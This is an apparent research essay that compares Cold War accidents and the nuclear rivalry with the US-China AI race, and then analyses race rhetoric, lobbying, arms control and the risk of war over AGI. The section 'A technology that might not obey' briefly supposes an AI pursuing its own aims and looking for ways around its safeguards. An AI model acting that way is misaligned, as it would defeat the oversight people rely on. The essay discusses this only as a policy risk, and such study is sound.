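The R-16 was the smaller missile the Soviet Union was waiting for. Its designer, Mikhail Yangel, and the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, hoped to launch one before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on November 7, 1960. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes their attempt at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan.

The crew fuelled the rocket on October 23. Safety rules required everyone not needed for the launch to leave, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. The range commander could hardly order Nedelin, his superior, to leave. Workers found a fuel leak, and then a faulty control panel burst the wrong seals, which meant the rocket could stand fuelled for no more than two days. The crew had no procedure for draining it, and draining would have ruined it for flight, so they repaired it on the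 pad while it was still fuelled.

The next day, technicians ran several tests and preparations at once to save time. Nedelin, who had received at least two calls from the Kremlin, sat within 20 metres of the rocket. Someone had left a switch in the wrong position after a test. When an operator reset it with the rocket's batteries already connected, the second-stage engine fired into the full fuel tank below. Yangel survived because he had gone to smoke a cigarette, but RussianSpaceWeb counts 92 dead, including Nedelin.

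The official commission blamed a flaw in the control system and overconfident managers, who had made decisions without thorough analysis. In the conclusions RussianSpaceWeb quotes, it did not blame the deadline, and it wanted tests to resume in November. The commission answered to Khrushchev, so it had little reason to criticize pressure from the Kremlin. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, suggest that political and cultural values had distorted safety management.

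Air & Space's *The Nedelin Disaster* calls the launch a rush job, but also cites the rocket engineer Boris Chertok's account that the R-16 was ahead of schedule. So the hurry seems to have come more from a wish to please Khrushchev than from immediate military need. The disaster is still the clearest of these cases of haste causing deaths, because the crew broke specific safety rules to avoid a delay. Secrecy made the disaster harder to learn from. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the official press did not reveal the truth until 1989.

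### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. Fans cooled them by blowing air through the core and out of tall chimneys. In 1947 Terence Price, a newly recruited scientist, calculated what a fire might release and raised the need for filters. The chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research, later insisted on filters, which some engineers called "Cockcroft's follies". By then the chimneys were well advanced, so builders had to put the filters at the top.

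The designers had also not known about Wigner energy, which builds up in graphite when neutrons bombard it. Operators had to release it from time to time by carefully heating the core. They had too few instruments to do this safely and a memo of less than a hundred words to guide them. In October 1957, during one of these operations, Pile No. 1 caught fire and burned for days. The filters caught some of the radioactive material, but enough escaped that the authorities banned milk from nearby farms.

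Sir William Penney led the inquiry into the accident, although he was also the customer for Windscale's plutonium. The inquiry's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* drew on interviews with 37 people over nine days. It concluded that operators had heated the core a second time too soon and too fast, and strongly criticized the organization. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report secret, partly to protect a new nuclear agreement with the United States, and published a shorter account that blamed instruments and operators' judgement.

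Lorna Arnold, the official historian, argued decades later that the operators had been brave and that the accident had become inevitable before they started. A review of her book, *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold* (RogerBW, 2015), gives the main causes as ignorance of Wigner energy at the design stage and outside pressure to make tritium for the British hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. Arnold thus found haste in the weapons programme rather than in the control room, where the inquiry had criticized it. She also thought the immediate cause was still uncertain, which limits how much of the fire anyone can attribute to the demand for tritium.

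### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The race to the Moon was a contest for prestige, but it used much of the same technology and many of the same engineers as the missile race. Kennedy had set the end of the 1960s as the deadline for a landing. On January 27, 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad.

The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. Because the rocket had no fuel in it, nobody had classified the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical teams were standing by. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* lists other signs of hurry. The manufacturer had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and staff received 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure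 the evening before the test.

The board found that the late revisions had not contributed to the fire. It mainly criticized people for neglecting ordinary questions of safety while absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed complacency after earlier American spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire. Safety concerns also influenced the choice of hatch, since NASA had considered a quick-opening one but feared that it might open by accident in space.

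A few weeks after the fire, General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of training Soviet cosmonauts, told an interviewer that the Americans had died because of unnecessary haste and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* compares this remark with the record of the new Soyuz spacecraft. All three of its uncrewed test flights had failed. One spacecraft was lost during re-entry, one flight ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad, and one spacecraft came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Managers skipped a fourth uncrewed test and launched Vladimir Komarov in April 1967. His parachutes failed, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

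The Soyuz 1 investigators concluded that air pressure had squeezed the parachute's container and jammed the parachute inside. They did not formally blame haste, and the chief designer, Vasilii Mishin, later denied that deadlines had caused any errors. But The Space Review attributes the accident to pressure to succeed before the anniversaries of 1967, alarm at the American lead, and a system that discouraged dissent. At least three officials had objected to the launch, though none foresaw a parachute failure, and earlier drop tests had not revealed the problem. A successful uncrewed flight would have tested the parachute better because it would have reproduced the pressure difference that jammed it. Soyuz 1 is therefore stronger evidence against haste than Apollo 1.

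These four accidents are famous because they were so severe, so they cannot show how often hurried projects fail. Schedule pressure can also arise without a close rival. In 1986, long after winning the race to the Moon, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings about the cold.

### Safety improvements during the race

NASA responded to the Apollo fire by removing most of the flammable material, designing a hatch that opened quickly and creating a flight-safety office independent of the programme's managers. The first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, about 20 months late. Astronauts still landed on the Moon in July 1969, before Kennedy's deadline and ahead of the Soviet Union. The delay did little harm to the United States, partly because the Soviet programme was also in trouble. Soviet engineers also redesigned the Soyuz parachute container,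 and Britain created a nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale fire.

Nuclear weapons also became safer. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where members of Congress had found alarmingly weak protection against unauthorized use. With these locks, called permissive action links, a crew could not arm a weapon without a code from higher command. Later that year a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in public and encouraged the Soviet Union to develop something similar. A lock on a rival's weapon made both countries safer, so the United States had little reason to keep the idea secret.

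Commanders worried that locks on nuclear weapons would delay a response to an attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the codes on Minuteman missiles to all zeros for years so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denied this. For the same reason, it had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, out of reach of a surprise attack. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The Air Force ended these flights only in 1968, after another bomber crashed in Greenland and scattered plutonium on the ice.

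### Deterrence or luck?

Other near misses came from false warnings and confusion. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm him. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing. In November 1979, a training scenario on an American warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack until officers checked with radar and satellite stations.

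In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, argued that nuclear weapons kept the peace because no leader could hope to gain from a war in which even a few surviving warheads would destroy cities. Scott Sagan, who studied American records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), replied that rational leaders do not control everything large organizations do. He found that safety devices sometimes caused new accidents, and that military organizations often hid their mistakes instead of learning from them. John Mueller doubted that nuclear weapons mattered so much, because the Second World War had already given both superpowers enough reason to avoid another. McNamara, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban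 crisis, came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

The absence of nuclear war does not settle the dispute. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent each year, the world would have had a 64 percent chance of getting through 45 years without one. At 2 percent a year, it would have had a 40 percent chance, and at 5 percent, only 10 percent. The record is therefore evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it is consistent with a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

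Near misses are ambiguous in the same way. Somebody caught each error, which suggests the safeguards worked, but sometimes the safeguard was one person's judgement. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. This reasoning is consistent with deterrence, since a small attack would have invited a devastating reply. But he also said he had been far from certain, and that his colleagues, who unlike him had only military training, would probably have reported an attack.

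## How is the Cold War used in arguments about AI, and does the comparison hold?

Politicians, executives and researchers use the Cold War to argue for opposite policies. Some want a crash programme to beat China, and others want an arms-control treaty with it. The comparison helps explain how fear, rumour and lobbying can speed up a race. It is less useful where the technologies differ. AI earns money, spreads as software and might act against its owners, so a race to build it could be harder to stop than the nuclear one. But the United States and China trade far more than the Cold War rivals did, which gives both more reason to avoid war.

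### A second Manhattan Project

In November 2024, all 12 members of the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would also give AI supplies its "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

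The USCC chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that the country that leads in certain technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. Jacob Helberg, a USCC commissioner, says in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) that countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted that balance.

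Helberg also told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article published the same day, found no evidence for this in the commission's report. The report runs to nearly 800 pages but mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it. Its technology chapter describes heavy Chinese investment in AI, but finds the United States ahead in most of what AI depends on, including chips and computing power. However, the commission receives classified briefings, so it may have had evidence it could not publish.

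Obsolete also lists technical mistakes by the commission. In one place the commission calls OpenAI a model, and it defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task". These mistakes are not evidence about China's aims, but engineers on a crash programme would need to know which definition of AGI to work towards.

The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. Four American technology companies planned to spend about twenty times that in 2026, so AGI hardly needs government funding. A new Manhattan Project would mainly add secrecy, central direction and priority access to scarce supplies.

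The idea has support in both parties. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, has called for a similar effort, Foreign Policy reported. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the government programme aims to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI.

The USCC's emphasis has changed. Its top proposal in 2025 was a new agency for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In *Two Loops*, USCC analyst Luong (2026) describes the US and China as following different strategies, with China betting on open models and wide use.

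### Two Sputnik moments

China had an AI "Sputnik moment" before the United States did. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat China's best player of the board game Go. USCC notes that Chinese commentators compared the defeat to Sputnik. Two months later China's cabinet published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the plan alarmed Americans.

The American version came in January 2025, when the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment". Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on the next trading day. But Sputnik was the first satellite, while R1 came four months after a similar OpenAI model and caused a shock because it was cheap, open and Chinese. Sputnik also showed that Soviet rockets might soon carry warheads to American cities, and R1, which anyone could download, posed no such threat.

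People who agree that their country has had a Sputnik moment can still disagree about what to do next. Congress responded to Sputnik by creating NASA and paying for more science education. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed that Trump was right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it made export controls more important.

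### The arms-control version

Others conclude from the Cold War that rivals can limit a dangerous technology. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* considers whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could become a model for AI.

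NIPP (2026), an American think tank that specializes in nuclear strategy, uses the same history to argue against such agreements. It expects that the courts would make American companies obey any rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this with Soviet behaviour under nuclear agreements. The Soviet Union did cheat, for example by building a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. But American satellites found the radar, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to dismantle it. The example supports NIPP's distrust, but it also shows that countries that do not trust each other can still benefit from an agreement if they can detect violations.

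### The "AI cold war" in academic writing

He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. They reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase, along with a selection of policy documents, and they distinguish it from milder phrases such as "AI competition". Calling the contest a cold war means treating AI as a matter of national security and the other country as an enemy, which can justify measures that a government would not take against a commercial rival.

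Writers who accept the phrase point out that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that software is harder than missiles to keep within borders, and that both armed forces are investing in it. He and Heeks found three main criticisms:

- The phrase exaggerates China's abilities.
- It serves technology companies and military contractors that want public money and less regulation.
- It does harm of its own, by encouraging each side to arm, discouraging joint research and feeding suspicion of Asian scientists.

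The first criticism no longer fits AI models well. The publications date from 2024 or earlier, and some rely on measures such as an index that ranked China 23rd in the world. That index measures how ready governments are to use AI, which is weak evidence of who can build the best models. Chinese developers have since stayed within months of the frontier, although the gap in computing power remains large. Searching for the phrase "AI cold war" also tends to find people with strong opinions about it, so the review is a better guide to the arguments than to how many experts hold each view.

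### Lobbying with the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues examine the companies' part in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). One of his co-authors presents much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which follows the story through advertisements, testimony, reports and lobbying campaigns, and compares it with Chinese policy. These are some of the examples:

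| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, speaking to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate | Restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would put America behind | Lighter regulation |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill that required safety tests |
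| 2025 | OpenAI, in its advice on the AI Action Plan | More than 30 mentions, with China invoked in every proposal | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Nobody has produced evidence that the Chinese project Altman described existed, and one intelligence official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". In the other examples, companies cite China to support policies they would have wanted anyway. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI companies, because it wins them government support.

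This method can show what companies said and what they stood to gain, but not whether they believed what they said or whether it influenced policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in 2024, for instance, but his stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, while two of its contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, were warning about China. But AI also improved a great deal in those years, which gave the Pentagon a reason to spend more regardless of the warnings.

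The companies say they are defending democracy. OpenAI told the White House that it wanted AI built on democratic principles to prevail over authoritarian AI. Transformer accepts that some people in the industry sincerely believe in the race. The companies disagree about how to win it. Anthropic wants strict controls on chips, while Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company would benefit from the policy it supports, so these positions reveal little about motives. Amodei's call for a slowdown is better evidence of sincerity, because a slowdown could reduce Anthropic's sales.

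Officials and executives also reinforce one another's views. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) describes technology executives and lawmakers gathering at the Hill and Valley Forum, which Helberg helped to found. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

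### Does race language change minds?

Voters may be harder to persuade than Congress. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an experiment in a survey of 2,000 Americans, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first urged the United States to stay ahead, the second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to common humanity.

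Only the plain warning about war had a clear effect, making people less willing to support more spending on military AI. The article about staying ahead changed little, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was under way. Because everyone had read this, the experiment could not measure the effect of the words "arms race" themselves. Many people saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China.

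In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which favours racing, Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. After years of talk about a race, most Americans were evidently not convinced that they had to give up safety to win it.

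### Private companies and more competitors

In the Cold War, governments owned the weapons and decided how many to build. Private companies build frontier AI, and governments sometimes learn of advances only when everyone else does. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither Washington nor Beijing knew much about DeepSeek's advances before they became famous.

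Private ownership makes an AI race harder to stop. An American president could cancel a missile program, but would need new laws or the companies' consent to slow down AI. But companies have to release products to make money, so they reveal more about their progress than a weapons laboratory would. That makes a frightening surprise less likely, except from models that companies keep for their own use.

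The number of competitors also adds to the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union owned more than 95 percent of the world's nuclear warheads for most of the Cold War, so two leaders could settle most of the important questions. The two main AI powers hold a similar share of computing capacity, but each contains several developers that compete with one another. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson describes a race between companies and a race between superpowers, both barely controlled and limited only by money and physical constraints.

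### Trade and civilian uses

American trade with the Soviet Union was about $4.5 billion (roughly $20 billion in today's money) in 1979, a peak year. American trade in goods with China was about $580 billion in 2024, though tariffs have since reduced it. The United States and China would both suffer badly if a war cut off that trade, which makes the AI race less dangerous than the nuclear one. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

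Trade can also speed up a race, because each side sells the other what it needs to compete. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, defends chip controls by citing a warning attributed to Lenin, that capitalists will sell the rope that hangs them. Historians have found no record that Lenin said it. The US government no longer heeds the warning consistently. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the consensus against selling key technology to rivals began to break down as American companies looked for growth abroad.

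AI's civilian uses also make the race more dangerous in one way and safer in another. In Richardson's equations, the cost of arms restrains each side. Nuclear reactors can produce electricity, but nuclear missiles earn no money. AI can pay for itself, which weakens that restraint and makes a pause more expensive. However, both countries can gain from AI's civilian uses at once, so each has less reason to fear the other's progress.

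Some of the advantage may come from ordinary commercial use. Luong argues that when Chinese factories use AI, they produce data that developers can use to improve it, and that American chip controls do little to interrupt this process. Cold War missiles had no comparable use in industry, so no country could gain a military lead this way.

### Copying and counting

Even with help from spies, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. An AI model is a set of files, so a thief does not have to repeat the training. Many Chinese developers give their models away, and by March 2026 users had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong.

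If rivals can soon copy AGI, being first is worth less, and governments have less reason to cut corners to build it first. This is the most reassuring difference from a race for lasting supremacy. But copying also makes dangerous abilities available to terrorists and criminals, who have less to fear from retaliation than governments do. A country that expected to lose its lead within months might also feel pressure to use that lead quickly.

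AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear missiles. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, and the two governments based arms-control agreements on what they could see. Analysts can estimate the size of a data centre from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's campus, but the same chips can run models for customers one week and train a more dangerous model the next. A better training method can also improve a model without visibly changing the building.

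Rumours of a secret AGI project are more dangerous than Cold War rumours about missiles because they are harder to disprove. Photographs of launch sites helped to disprove the missile gap, but no photograph could show that a secret AGI project does not exist. Publicly released AI is much easier to assess. Any American laboratory can test a Chinese model that its maker has released, whereas the Pentagon could not test a Soviet missile.

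### Is there a finish line?

Graylin's main criticism of the race story is that AI has no finish line. Developers keep improving their models, and rivals keep copying them. Even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Graylin distinguishes four kinds of contest: a simple race to reach a benchmark first, an arms race based on secrecy and denial, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race to get the most people to build on one's technology. Graylin argues that the United States has put too much effort into the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes in innovation and platforms.

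Much of Graylin's evidence is about which AI models people use and how quickly they adopt them. In April 2026, four of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Being first to develop a technology also matters less if an army is slow to adopt it. Graylin says the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran using a 20-month-old version of Claude.

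This evidence comes from a period in which people still did most AI research. An intelligence explosion might make a lead of a few months decisive, in which case the race would have something like a finish line. Graylin also estimated that China was two to three months behind, which is a shorter lag than in most recent estimates.

A race becomes more dangerous when competitors believe it has a finish line, even if it doesn't. In the models of repeated races, threats of future punishment no longer deter a competitor that expects to win in the next round. Once both nuclear superpowers had large arsenals, neither could expect a final victory, and they learned to live with an open-ended rivalry.

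The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could attack Chinese projects, sell China access, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. If it were unwilling to use force, it might gain little by rushing. American leaders faced a similar problem during their nuclear monopoly, when they had no acceptable way to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

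Graylin prefers to compare AI competition to a stag hunt rather than an arms race. In this coordination game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Graylin sees the United States as chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares by putting AI to practical use. The comparison assumes that one country cannot build superintelligence alone, which nobody has shown. It works better if the stag is *safe* superintelligence, which two countries might reach only if neither rushed.

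### A technology that might not obey

A nuclear warhead cannot copy itself, deceive its operators or decide to launch. The closest Cold War equivalents to losing control of AI were accidents and false alarms caused by human error and technical faults. An AI system that pursued its own aims could also look for ways around its safeguards.

Some Manhattan Project physicists did have one comparable fear in 1942, that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread, and the project went ahead. AI researchers cannot yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

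This difference makes racing more dangerous, because the winner could be the first to be harmed by the AI it rushed to build. It also gives the rivals a stronger reason to cooperate. As with the locks on nuclear weapons, each side would be safer if its rival had good methods of controlling AI. But some of these methods also make AI more useful, so governments may be reluctant to share them.

### Can talk of a race start one?

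Talk of a race can start one if each government would prefer restraint but expects the other to race. Transformer reports that American policy was already discouraging some Chinese advocates of caution in 2025. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan, which opens with a call for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become true if enough people act on it.

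One person's remark is weak evidence about a government, and actions probably matter more than slogans. Chinese officials would notice the loss of Nvidia's chips even if nobody used the phrase "AI race". Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American restrictions lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, and this leads to harsher restrictions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that the American approach could cause a conflict and prevent agreement on AI safety. Both are mainly about what governments do.

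Race language has also had less effect than its critics fear. After eight years of American warnings about a race, China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and its AI Plus plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI. In the United States, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the Pentagon adopted a strategy in January 2026 based on the view that moving too slowly is a greater risk than moving imperfectly. But the strategy did not receive the funding needed to carry it out.

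People who take the rivalry seriously reply that denying it would be dangerous too. Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told a House committee that China is "a fast-following adversary". In Mahmood's account, China lacks the capital, talent and chips to match its ambitions, so it relies increasingly on theft. In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) expect China to dominate most of the industries that national power depends on unless Western policy changes.

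These arguments do not depend on China racing to build AGI. If China mainly follows and copies, the United States has good reason to protect its models from theft, but it can do that without rushing to build more powerful ones. American laboratories might neglect security if they believed they had no rival. A government that had ignored a rival's progress might also overreact when it noticed, as many Americans did after Sputnik. Graylin criticizes the race story but agrees that the competition is real and that some export controls are justified.

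### Electrification and the space race

China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as Transformer notes. Electricity is a useful comparison because its benefits came slowly. The economist Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners made the largest gains only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings.

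In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States overtook its rivals before the First World War by spreading new machinery and engineering skills widely, not by leading in every new industry. If AI is like electricity, a few months' lead in developing the most advanced systems matters much less than good training and wide adoption, and no country needs to skip safety tests to stay ahead.

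AI has already departed from this pattern in some ways. Electrification required new wires and factories, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. More importantly, AI may be able to design better AI, and electrification had no equivalent. The comparison with electrification works for AI that remains a tool for human workers, but it leaves out rapid self-improvement and loss of control, the two possibilities that worry people most about AGI.

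Graylin prefers a comparison with the space race, which produced inventions that benefited everyone, and gives GPS, Teflon and the forerunner of the internet as examples. But a DuPont chemist discovered Teflon in 1938, before the space race began, and the Manhattan Project used it to protect equipment from corrosive uranium gas. The Pentagon paid for GPS and the internet's forerunner. The space race did produce useful technology, but these three are better evidence that military research can have civilian benefits.

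The space race also had a clear finish line, which Graylin says AI lacks, and haste to reach it contributed to the death of at least one cosmonaut. It appeals as a model mainly because the loser could accept defeat. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in 1963, and American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but remained a superpower. A country that believed AGI would let its rival disarm or dominate it could not accept defeat as easily.

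## Could an AGI race lead to war, and could the threat of sabotage prevent it?

An AGI race could lead to war if one government believed its rival was about to gain lasting power over it. RAND researchers think a deliberate attack on an AGI programme is unlikely, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and neither could be sure of destroying the other's programme. Some strategists want to prevent a race by openly threatening sabotage. The threat might discourage a reckless bid for superintelligence, but only if each side could detect the other's bid and stop it in time.

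### Routes from a race to a war

A state launches a preventive attack because it would rather fight now than later, when its rival will be stronger. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why negotiation may fail to avert such a war. The rising state can promise not to abuse its future power, but once it has that power, nothing forces it to keep the promise. AGI could make this problem severe if it changed the balance of power quickly and permanently.

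War could also begin because two governments disagreed about which was stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can't count AI the way they count missiles, so each side might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its weapons. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that hacking can also have a calming effect, because commanders who suspect that someone has hacked their systems have reason not to start a complicated operation. Hacking would have this effect only if commanders suspected it.

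AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, warns in the same collection of a "flash war". The term is modelled on the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Military systems that react to one another at machine speed could escalate a clash before anyone understood it, and a hotline between presidents might be too slow to help.

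The United States and China have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule. A weaker state might automate its launch decisions for fear of losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", for that reason.

### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States supplies the island with weapons. Taiwanese factories also make most of the world's advanced chips.

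Taiwan's chip factories give China reasons both for and against an attack. A war would probably stop production, and Chinese electronics companies buy Taiwanese chips as well. But American export controls already keep the best AI chips from China, so a halt would set back American AI developers more than Chinese ones. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race to AGI might see that as an advantage. Capturing the factories would help China less than halting production, because they cannot run for long without foreign machines, parts and software.

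AGI could matter in a war over Taiwan even if it left the nuclear balance unchanged. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in the war. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry during such a war, whatever its cause.

### Would a government attack a rival's AGI programme?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. It concludes that war is unlikely in all three, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. According to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the paper's answer depends on four things: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how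 much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

A rough calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance *q* that a rival's AGI would let it dominate the leader's country, and a chance *s* that an attack would prevent this. Let *n* be the amount by which an attack would raise the chance of nuclear war. If domination and nuclear war are equally bad, and nothing else matters, attacking makes sense only if

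*q* × *s* > *n*.

A leader who puts *q* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.5 should attack only if the added risk of nuclear war is below 10 percent. With the same *s*, a leader who is certain that AGI means domination would accept an added risk of up to 50 percent. If war seems likely anyway, *n* is smaller and an attack looks better.

#### Would leaders believe the threat?

Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until they see strong evidence of it. The doubts about AGI among Chinese policy advisers are consistent with this. But in the IAPS review *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because American developers probably cannot keep Chinese spies out.

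Opinions could change quickly if an intelligence explosion began. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for government advisers, because leaders need to understand how powerful AI might become, but understanding this may make them more willing to attack.

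#### Could they destroy the target?

Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Ending an AGI programme would be much harder, because its engineers would keep their knowledge and copies of its models might survive elsewhere. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret nuclear programme. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading data centres out, reinforcing them and building spare ones, so that an attack would achieve even less.

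#### Would they risk nuclear retaliation?

Mueller thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals should do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. Some smaller attacks would almost certainly not provoke a nuclear response, but nobody can know the threshold in advance. Hackers or saboteurs might also hope the victim would never find out who sent them.

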